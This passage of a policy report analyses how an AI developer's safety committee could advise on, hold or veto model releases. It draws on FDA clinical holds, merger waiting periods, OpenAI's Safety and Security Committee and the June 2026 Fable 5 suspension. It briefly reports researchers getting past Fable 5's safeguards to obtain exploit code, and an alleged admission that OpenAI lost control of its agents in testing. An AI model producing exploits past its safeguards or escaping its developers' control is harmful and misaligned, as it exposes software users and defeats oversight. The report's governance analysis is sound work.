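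The signed statement would also be useful in later lawsuits because it shows what management knew and when. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the attorney general's allegation that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored warning signs despite assuring the public that its tests ran under strict controls. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and no court has ruled on the claims. If management had signed a statement rejecting specific advice, the state would have had less to reconstruct about what management knew.

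But the prospect of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to write less. Lawyers would draft the explanations and remove anything a plaintiff could quote. Management might ask the committee to raise its concerns by phone, or to turn a recommendation into a "suggestion" that needs no public answer. If management appoints the members, as at OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, some would probably agree. The published record would then show few departures from the committee's advice, even if the committee had serious doubts about many releases. Requiring the committee to write a recommendation for every covered release, including those it supports, would make it harder to avoid disclosure this way. Developers might also challenge the duty to publish as compelled speech.

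The more basic objection is that even if management honestly explains in detail why it is releasing a dangerous model, the public is better informed but the model is just as dangerous. Comply-or-explain therefore suits releases that the developer can still withdraw and is a poor fit for open weights, which cannot be withdrawn.

### The worked case under both powers

Suppose on day −5, the day after testers find the bypass, the committee recommends delaying the release until engineers repair the safeguard. If the committee can only advise, the chief executive can still release the model on day 0 as planned, and the public may never learn that the committee objected.

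Under comply-or-explain with three days' notice, the chief executive must decide at least three days before launch (day −3). The public statement could read: "The safety committee recommended a delay because of a weakness in a safeguard against cyber misuse. We are releasing on schedule because only 200 vetted customers will have access until the repair is complete." The launch date doesn't change, but management has to find a reason that outsiders might accept. In this example, it limits access to the model, which it might not have done if it could have ignored the advice in private.

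The company might also release the model to everyone and write that its monitoring is good enough. Suppose the repair would take ten days, following the advice to wait would cost $200 million, and management puts the chance of an attack at 10%. If the explanation would hurt the company only after an attack, waiting would be cheaper only if the explanation added more than $2 billion to the company's losses from that attack. If the repair took one day, the threshold would fall to $200 million, and the prospect of losing a few large customers might be enough to make management wait.

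## Time-limited holds on a release

A suspensory hold blocks a release for a fixed time so that staff can investigate or repair the problem. Under comply-or-explain, management can still release the model on the planned day.

American law has required similar delays before drug trials and large mergers for decades. Both procedures start with a 30-day wait, but they differ in what happens if the government objects.

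### Clinical holds

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with its laboratory results and trial plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency notifies the company of a clinical hold. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

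The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way.

1. The FDA identifies a ground for the hold. In a first trial on humans, this can be an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, misleading information for those investigators, or too little data to judge the risk. In later trials, the FDA can also object to a plan that clearly cannot meet its own aims.
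2. The agency tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.
3. It issues the order, by telephone if necessary, with a brief reason. A written explanation must follow within 30 days.
4. The company answers every point in the order. The FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain in writing why it is keeping it.

Congress imposed the deadline in the last step, and the FDA added it to its rules in 1998. If the FDA misses the deadline, the company still may not start the trial. A trial can therefore begin without a response from the FDA if no hold has been imposed, but not once a hold is in place. A hold has no maximum length, though the FDA may declare an application inactive after a year on hold.

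A hold can also be partial, according to FDA guidance, so the agency might forbid a high dose and allow a low one.

Two FDA researchers, Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, found that the agency placed holds on about 9% of the new applications in a one-year sample from 2013.

### Merger waiting periods

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period* forbids them to complete the deal until both sides have filed and the waiting period has expired. The wait is normally 30 days, but Legal 500 notes that it is 15 for cash tender offers (bids to buy shares directly from shareholders) and certain bankruptcies.

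Before the wait ends, either agency can cut it short or ask the companies for more information, known as a second request. A second request normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have provided the information. Only a court can extend it further. When the wait ends, the companies may merge unless the government has obtained a court order against the deal.

Second requests are rare. In fiscal year 2022, companies reported 3,152 deals and the agencies issued 47 second requests. But these investigations can take most of a year, because companies often need months to collect the documents.

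| Delay | The clock starts when | It can be longer if | If nobody acts by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wait before a drug trial | The FDA receives the application | The FDA orders a clinical hold | The trial may begin |
| FDA review of a company's answer to a clinical hold | The FDA receives a complete answer | The FDA finds the answer inadequate and keeps the hold | The trial stays stopped |
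| Merger waiting period | Both companies have filed | An agency requests more information or a court grants an extension | The merger may go ahead |

### Choices for a law on model releases

A legislature could copy the first 30-day wait and apply it to every release. In the worked case, the file arrives on day −10, so the wait would end on day 20 and cost the developer $400 million even if the committee found nothing wrong. The developer could avoid the loss by sending the file 20 days earlier, but the file would then be less complete. A hold that starts only when the committee objects costs the developer nothing if the release is harmless.

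The committee should be able to order a hold quickly, since it may learn of a problem days before launch. It could do so by telephone, as the FDA can, and explain the hold in writing afterwards. The FDA has 30 days to provide its written explanation, but many holds on a release would be shorter than that, so a two-day deadline would be more sensible.

The explanation for a hold should name a specific risk, the evidence for it and what would remove the risk. The committee shouldn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because it needs the hold to find out whether it is. The FDA can likewise impose a hold because it has too little information. The law could reasonably require more for an extension, such as a confirmed defect and a schedule for repairing it.

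The committee should also be able to order a partial hold and lift any hold early. It could withhold a cyber feature while the rest of the model goes on sale, or limit access to vetted customers.

The most important choice is what happens if a hold expires before the committee agrees whether to extend it. If the default is release, management can launch the model, and a committee that wrongly lets the hold lapse exposes the public to an unsafe model. If the default is no release, the model is held until the committee decides. A slow or divided committee could then block a harmless model without voting against it, which would make the hold work much like a veto.

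The FDA lets some trials start unless it objects, while others need its approval first. For certain research on people who cannot give informed consent, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* requires the agency's written authorisation before the trial starts. A law on AI could make a similar distinction. Release by default is tolerable for a model that the developer can withdraw, but open weights should stay unpublished until the committee agrees.

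The expiry of a hold should not count as approval. The government may still challenge a merger after the waiting period has ended. Similarly, a developer shouldn't be able to advertise that its model passed a safety review when the committee ran out of time to decide.

### How long a hold should last

A longer hold gives staff more time to find and repair a defect, but it also costs more. Let T be the length of the hold in days, q(T) the chance that the extra time finds and fixes the defect, H the harm that the repair avoids, and c the cost of a day's delay. The hold is worth its cost if

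q(T) × H > c × T

This example uses the daily cost of $20 million from the worked case and an assumed H of $5 billion. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Length of hold | Chance of a fix | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | $500 million | $280 million | +$220 million |
| 30 days | 12% | $600 million | $600 million | 0 |

The 30-day hold breaks even overall, but its last 16 days cost $320 million and avoid only $100 million of expected harm, because they raise the chance of a fix by two percentage points. A day's delay costs 0.4% of H, so another day is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a fix by at least 0.4 percentage points. Between days 14 and 30, the average gain is about 0.13 points a day. A committee considering an extension should therefore compare the cost of the extra days with the harm they are likely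 to avoid, and ignore how well the first part of the hold went.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. H has to be the expected harm, which includes the chance that an attack happens. If a successful attack would do $5 billion of damage but has only a 10% chance of happening, H is $500 million. The 14-day hold then avoids $50 million of expected harm and costs $280 million.

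The chance of a fix varies just as much. A 10% chance might be realistic when testers are looking for a defect that may not exist. In the worked case, testers have already found the bypass. If engineers expect to repair it in ten days, the chance of a fix within 14 days might be 80%. Even with H at $500 million, the hold would then avoid $400 million of expected harm and be worth its cost. This is a good reason to use holds mainly for known defects.

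Management would supply the estimate of a hold's daily cost and has an interest in exaggerating it. The formula also compares a cost borne by the developer with harm that would fall mostly on other people. A committee could still use the calculation to compare a short hold with a long one, but a precise answer would be misleading.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government stopped access to Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, without a law designed for the purpose. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

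The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary cooperation over new frontier models. |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for access by foreign nationals. Anthropic shuts both models down for everyone. |
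| 26 June | Commerce allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public. |

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it had to switch both models off worldwide.

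The executive order ten days earlier had given Lutnick no power to do this. It describes a voluntary arrangement that could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence for releasing a model.

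Lutnick relied on export controls, which limit the technology that companies may send abroad. His letter cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. A letter under the second provision takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had often sent similar letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

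Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user sees only the answers and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote access to software as outside the export controls, and that a bill then before Congress would have added the power to control it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and found the legal framework plausible on its face, because some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology.

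No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to help operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that several weaker models could find them too. If Anthropic was right, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But the evidence for Anthropic's claims came from its own tests.

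During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. In exchange for the withdrawal of the controls, the company promised to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help work out standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had met the department's concern about foreign nationals.

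### How a committee's hold would differ

Lutnick's order came three days after the release, when customers were already using the model. A safety committee would normally act before launch, so a hold would disappoint customers but not interrupt their work. The committee would also know more, because it would have the developer's test file and could question the staff who wrote it.

The committee would have to give reasons and an end date for a hold. The government's letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Six days later, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick in a letter what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration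 Regulations*, 2026). A statute on committee holds should answer these questions in advance.

An open-ended order also gives the government a lot of bargaining power. Anthropic promised much more than the repair of one bypass, and it had good reason to do so while its best models were earning nothing. A committee whose hold expires after 14 days could not demand as much. The time limit protects management against unrelated demands, but it also lets management wait for the hold to expire.

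The government's order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A committee's hold should stop the release but let repair work continue, within any limits the committee has set on internal use.

A government can enforce an order with criminal and civil penalties and can apply the same rule to every developer, whereas a committee can only hold back its own company's model. The Commerce Department didn't apply the same rule to every developer in June, though OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers that month at the government's request.

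The government might still act after a committee's hold expires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026). He also said letters like Lutnick's do not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. But a safety committee could not count on such a letter arriving in time, and the legal doubts about it remain.

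### How each side could misuse a hold

Management could try to outlast a hold by answering questions slowly and sending the last test results an hour before the deadline. Merger law deals with this by extending the waiting period until the companies have supplied the information. A law on AI releases could likewise pause the time limit while the committee waits for information from the developer. The committee would then be tempted to keep asking for more, so it should have to send a single list of requests within three days of ordering the hold and add to it only if new facts emerge.

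An incomplete file causes a similar problem. In the worked case, the file arrived four days before testers discovered the bypass, and a developer could deliberately submit one before finishing the most awkward tests. The committee could have two days to name anything missing, after which the file would count as complete unless a serious new finding reopened it. The possibility of reopening might discourage a developer from looking for problems after submission, so the law should require certain tests beforehand.

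The committee could renew a hold repeatedly. Five consecutive 14-day holds would cost this developer $1.4 billion and amount to a veto that the legislature never granted. The best protection is the rule in merger law that only a court can extend the wait beyond its fixed limits. A committee might be allowed to extend a hold once, by 14 days, if it has confirmed a defect and a repair is under way. Any further extension would need approval from a court or regulator. The limit should apply to the release as a whole. Otherwise, the committee could divide one objection into three and order a hold for each.

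Management might also offer a short delay to avoid a formal hold. Merging companies do something similar when they withdraw and refile their notification, which gives the agency another 30 days and may spare the companies a second request. A voluntary delay is often sensible, but it should count towards the limit and appear in the committee's records, so that neither side can use it to get around the rules.

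### The worked case under a hold

On day −5 the committee orders a 14-day hold, which expires at the end of day 9. If the repair takes ten days, engineers finish it on day 5. Testers then spend two days attacking the new safeguard, and the committee lifts the hold on day 7. The delay costs the developer seven days of sales, or $140 million, but the model still reaches customers 13 days before the rival's.

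The committee could reduce the loss with a partial hold that lets 200 vetted customers start on day 0. Management chose the same restriction under comply-or-explain, but it could have chosen a full release, which the hold would prevent.

Now suppose the repair takes 30 days and ends on day 25. The committee uses its one extension, and the hold runs until the end of day 23. By then the developer has lost $480 million and the rival has been on the market since day 20. Unless a court or regulator intervenes, management may release the model on day 24 with the bypass still open. That would gain only one day, so a sensible chief executive would probably wait for the repair. But if the repair needed another three months, waiting would cost about $1.8 billion more, and the committee could no longer prevent the release.

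## Binding vetoes

Unlike a hold, a binding veto has no expiry date, so the developer cannot release the model until the committee approves it.

### What makes a veto binding

A committee has a binding veto only if the rules meet three conditions:

- Management cannot lawfully release a model without the committee's approval.
- Neither management nor the board can replace the committee's members to get that approval.
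- The committee can refuse a model that passes the company's own safety thresholds.

A duty to get approval is stricter than a committee's right to object, because the developer has to wait if the committee hasn't finished its review by launch day. The duty also covers releases the committee never hears about. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. The release came before OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee existed, but if the allegation is true, a committee that could only object would have had no chance to do so.

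The condition on membership prevents the board from overriding a veto indirectly. Otherwise, the board could replace three of five members with friendlier ones and get any release approved. A statute could give members fixed terms and allow the board to remove them only for misconduct or incapacity. During a disputed review, it could also require a court's consent for any removal.

A company sets its thresholds before it knows how a new model will behave, and usually for dangers it already expects. If the committee could veto only models that crossed a threshold, it could not block a model for a failure that nobody had thought to measure. Management could also weaken the veto by raising the thresholds.

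### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). It later added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the board passed a resolution setting out the committee's authority.

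The two states became involved when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both supervise charities, and they agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains these terms on the SSC:

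- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, which controls the commercial company.
- A contract between the two gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The attorney general receives a copy, including any material amendments.
- The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it.
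- The chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases and the same rule about the chair.

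The agreements clearly meet the condition on thresholds. They probably meet the condition on approval too, but the wording is ambiguous. An "approval right" suggests that the company must wait for the committee to approve a release, while a power to halt releases suggests that it may proceed until the committee stops it. Stokel-Walker describes the second arrangement, in which the chief executive decides and the committee can intervene. The contract would presumably settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

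The condition on membership is the weak point, because nothing in the memorandum stops the nonprofit's board from replacing SSC members during a dispute. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and the nonprofit's board would have to choose the committee's chair from the other two. It might not have to give the attorney general advance notice of new members, because they do not obviously change the committee's authority. Even if it did, the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice, although it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company.

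The SSC's veto therefore seems to bind the chief executive but perhaps not the nonprofit's board. The attorney general could argue that packing the committee would break the promise that it will "continue to have the authority" to halt releases. The San Francisco Superior Court would hear that dispute, but no such case has arisen.

The scope of the veto is also unclear. OpenAI has not explained what it counts as "safety and security" or published the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders therefore don't know what approval rights the SSC has in practice, or whether those rights would survive if OpenAI sold shares to the public. The attorney general should have the contract and could in principle check.

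### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Nobody had pushed back, he said.

The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve releases as a formality. The informal delays are particularly plausible, since a company that needs the committee's approval has a reason to answer its questions. But Kolter did not identify the models in the quoted testimony, and he was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that management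 could easily accept. The committee's power would face a harder test if it blocked a launch that OpenAI badly wanted.

Critics doubt that the committee could handle such a confrontation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

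The nonprofit could probably get more help if it asked. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about the amount, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee may already borrow the company's safety staff, but they report to management.

The SSC's role in the events before the Hugging Face attack is unknown, though OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. The memorandum entitles the chair to any safety information that the company's board receives, but this would not have helped with the June alert if the alert never got past the on-call team.

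The Hugging Face incident was also one of many. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November against both the nonprofit and the company, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The SSC's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could presumably have demanded changes to those tests if it had known about the problem.

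In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. He attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The memorandum required the nonprofit to have a second director who does not sit on both boards by late October, and his appointment met that requirement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, calls the appointment the bare minimum.

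In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these estimates as personal beliefs, not the output of a precise model, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The committee now has a second technical expert, who would presumably be willing to oppose a launch. But he has only one vote, and his appointment, as announced, came with no new powers or staff for the committee.

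OpenAI could answer many of these questions in its first annual report on its mission, which the memorandum required by about the end of October 2026. It had not published the report when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and it is unclear whether it has since. The memorandum requires the report to show progress towards the mission but not to mention the SSC.

### Quality control units in drug factories

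American drug manufacturers have been subject to an in-house veto for decades. Under section 211.22 of the federal drug regulations, each manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every batch of a drug, along with its ingredients, packaging and labels. The company chooses the unit's members, who are usually its own employees.

1. A laboratory tests the batch against written specifications.
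2. The unit reviews the production records and checks that staff have investigated any unexplained discrepancy.
3. The unit approves or rejects the batch, and the company may ship it only if the unit approves.

The unit can reject a batch that has passed its laboratory tests if the records show that something went wrong in production. A safety committee would need the same freedom to refuse a model that has passed its tests.

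The veto is effective because a drug made in breach of these rules is legally "adulterated", even if there is nothing wrong with the pills. Shipping it across state lines is a federal offence. FDA inspectors visit factories and read the batch records, so they can find a missing approval without proving that the drug would hurt anyone. The agency can then ask a court to have the drugs seized or to stop production, and it can block imports. A law on AI could likewise make it unlawful to release a model without the committee's written approval, however safe the model turned out to be. (The European Union goes further and requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch of medicine.)

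Even so, quality units often fail. FDA inspectors regularly cite section 211.22, and in many warning letters the agency accuses a company of giving the unit too little authority or the unit of not using it. In late 2022, inspectors found bags of torn-up records at a factory in India owned by Intas, and the FDA criticised the quality unit's oversight in a warning letter the following year. Intas had by then suspended production, which contributed to an American shortage of the cancer drug cisplatin and showed that enforcing a veto can hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

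A case at the British company GSK shows how management can ignore quality staff. In 2002 the FDA sent GSK a warning letter about its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, and the company sent a quality manager, Cheryl Eckard, to help fix the problems. According to her later lawsuit, she recommended that GSK stop shipping drugs from the factory, and the company dismissed her in 2003 after she kept raising her concerns. GSK was not penalized until 2010, eight years after the warning letter, when it agreed to pay $750 million and a subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to distributing adulterated drugs. Eckard worked for the parent company's quality department and did not hold the factory's formal veto, but a quality unit that management can dismiss would face the same pressure.

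Quality units have an easier task than a safety committee would, because they compare a batch with specifications fixed in advance. A committee would have to judge dangers for which there may be no reliable test.

### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, also have to make uncertain judgments about whether a study's risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. A board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. Under section 46.112 of the federal rules on human research, officials of the university or hospital may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused.

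A board has at least five members, including at least one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Members cannot review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. If a board refuses a study, it must explain why and let the researcher respond.

The government enforces the veto mainly through research funding. An institution must promise to follow the rules before it can receive federal funds for research on people, and it can lose the funds if it breaks them. In 2001 a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University that an ethics board had approved, and the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The threat of losing funds can make an institution take its board seriously, but it can't guarantee that the board makes good decisions. It would also have little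 effect on an AI developer funded by sales and private investment.

The Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, tested commercial ethics boards in 2009 by inventing a surgical gel and a company to sell it. Two boards refused the fictitious study, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it. The FDA then sent Coast a warning letter, and the firm soon closed. Three boards are too few to measure how often such mistakes happen, but the test showed that a sponsor might get around a refusal by trying another board. An AI law should therefore assign each model to one committee and prevent developers from changing committees by transferring the model to a sister company.

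| | OpenAI's SSC | Quality control unit | Research ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Contract and agreements with two states | Federal regulation | Federal regulation |
| Who chooses the members | The nonprofit's board | The manufacturer | The institution or a commercial board's owner |
| Who checks from outside | Attorneys general, through meetings and notices | FDA inspectors | Federal agencies |
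| Main consequence of ignoring a refusal | A possible lawsuit | The drug becomes unlawful to sell | Loss of research funds |

Neither regulation does much to stop an institution from replacing members it dislikes. This may be tolerable for a single batch of pills or a small study, but a frontier release can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A law on AI would need to protect members more strongly than either regulation does.

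### Arguments against a binding veto

A committee can block a harmless model, and nobody inside the company can correct the mistake. Members may lean towards refusal because the public would blame them for an attack by a model they approved, while few people would notice the benefits of a model they blocked. An unreleased cyber model cannot find the flaws in a hospital's software, for example. Even a justified delay can hurt the company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

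The law can reduce these errors by requiring the same kind of written reasons for a veto as for a hold. Management could then resubmit the model with new evidence, and the committee could approve a narrower release in the meantime. These measures wouldn't help if the committee is wrong and refuses to change its mind.

Other critics expect a committee to make the opposite mistake and approve everything because its members have become too close to the company. In September, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members, runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, bank executives whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to both boards in July, also lead companies that buy from OpenAI. A statute could exclude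 people with such ties from the committee, but it would also exclude some who understand the technology.

Independent evidence would also help. According to ITPro, the outside assessors now working at OpenAI can access unfinished versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. The law could require assessors like these to report to both the safety committee and management. The number of refusals would be a poor measure of the committee's independence, because management may submit only the models it expects the committee to approve.

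A binding veto can also stop a launch that nobody considers dangerous, for example if two members are absent and the vote is tied. Research ethics boards partly avoid this problem by letting one experienced member approve certain low-risk studies alone, although only the full board can refuse one. A safety committee could use the same rule for minor updates and appoint substitutes for absent members. For difficult cases, a deadline after which the model counts as approved would reduce the veto to a temporary hold.

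Finally, the members would have great power but bear few of the consequences. If they block a release, employees and investors lose money, and if they approve a dangerous one, management can blame them. The second problem is easier to solve, because the law could provide that approval only permits a release and that management remains responsible for its decision to launch. In research on people, officials can likewise stop a study that a review board has approved. To make members more accountable for refusals, the law could require them to record their votes and reasons, and let a court remove them for misconduct. But the company's board couldn't dismiss them merely for being too cautious, so a binding veto would still leave them partly unaccountable.

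### The worked case under a veto

On day −5 the committee refuses to approve the model until engineers have repaired the bypass and testers have spent two days attacking the new safeguard. The table compares this refusal with the 14-day hold and its single extension, again assuming that each day of delay costs $20 million.

| Length of repair | Release under the hold | Release under the veto | Cost of delay under the veto |
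|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Day 7, repaired | Day 7, repaired | $140 million |
| 30 days | As early as day 24, with the bypass open | Day 27, repaired | $540 million |
| 120 days | As early as day 24, with the bypass open | Day 117, repaired | $2.34 billion |

The veto and the hold have the same result if the repair is quick. If it is slow, the veto keeps the dangerous version off the market, but the delay can cost more than the harm it prevents. If the expected harm is again $500 million (a 10% chance of $5 billion in damage), waiting ten days for a repair costs much less than that, and waiting 30 days costs slightly more. A delay until day 117 would be worth its cost only if the chance of an attack were at least about 47%.

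When a repair is that slow, a sensible committee would allow a limited release, as it could under a partial hold. But it could also refuse one, and management would have to accept the refusal.

On day −3, management might ask the board to replace two of the committee's five members so that a new majority can approve the full release on day 0. A statute that protects the members would make this unlawful. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, the board might be able to replace them, and the developer would then launch on time with the committee's approval while the bypass was still open.

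## Resolving deadlock between the committee and management

A committee with a binding veto and the developer's management may never agree on what a model needs before release. A law therefore needs a procedure for ending the dispute and a rule on whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.

### How a disagreement can stall

The simplest deadlock is a tied vote. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. If they disagree, the vote is tied. A statute can prevent most ties by requiring an odd number of members, and should specify whether a tie counts as approval or refusal.

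A committee might also miss the deadline for explaining in writing why it refused a release, which leaves engineers unsure what to fix. The law could make the refusal lapse in that case.

Sometimes the committee will ask for a test that management won't run. In the worked case, it might want an outside team to attack the safeguard for three weeks. The request could be a delaying tactic or the only way to find out whether the safeguard works. Either way, management has a reason to refuse, because the test might produce a bad result. The committee should be able to commission the test at the developer's expense, unless a neutral expert finds it unnecessary.

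The two sides may disagree about whether the committee has any authority over an event. For example, safety staff might certify that an update adds no material risk, while the committee suspects that it does. If management made the final decision about the committee's authority, it could avoid the committee. Letting the committee decide provisionally and giving management a quick appeal would be safer.

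### Why the default matters

The side that gets its way while a dispute continues is under little pressure to settle it. Suppose the committee in the worked case demands that the developer leave out a cyber feature worth $60 million in sales, and the procedure for settling the dispute takes ten days. If the model can't be released in the meantime, contesting the demand costs management $200 million even if it wins, so giving up the feature is cheaper whether or not the demand is reasonable.

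If the developer may release the model during the dispute, management has no financial reason to compromise. The committee could win on day 10, but by then attackers might have been using the bypass for over a week.

Withholding the release until the dispute is resolved is the better default when the danger is serious, but it gives the committee a lot of power, because its members don't lose any sales by waiting. A short deadline for resolving the dispute limits this power. If the procedure took three days, contesting the committee's demand would cost $60 million, the same as giving up the feature, so management would have more reason to contest demands it thinks are wrong. Giving vetted customers limited access during the dispute would also reduce the pressure on management.

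### Procedures and time limits

The table lists six ways to settle a dispute after the committee refuses a release. The time limits are suggestions, and the last column assumes the model stays unreleased until the procedure ends.

| Procedure | Steps and time limit | Who wins when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | The committee lists its conditions within two days. Management has one day to accept them. | The committee |
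| Second vote by a larger majority | The committee hears management and votes again within three days. The refusal stands only if four of the five members support it. | Management, because the refusal lapses |
| Appeal to independent directors | Directors with no executive job or large shareholding hear both sides and decide within five days. | The committee |
| Neutral technical expert | An expert from a list agreed in advance examines the disputed evidence and decides within seven days. | The committee, until a second expert decides |
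| Referral to a regulator | The regulator receives both sides' evidence and decides within 15 days. | Management if silence counts as permission, otherwise the committee |
| Court | Either side asks a judge for an order. A temporary order may take days, but a full ruling has no reliable deadline. | The committee, unless the judge orders otherwise |

The committee and management should try conditional approval first because it is quick and often gives both sides most of what they want. The conditions have to be specific enough to check, such as "no more than 200 customers until testers fail to reproduce the bypass". If management breaks a condition, the approval should end automatically.

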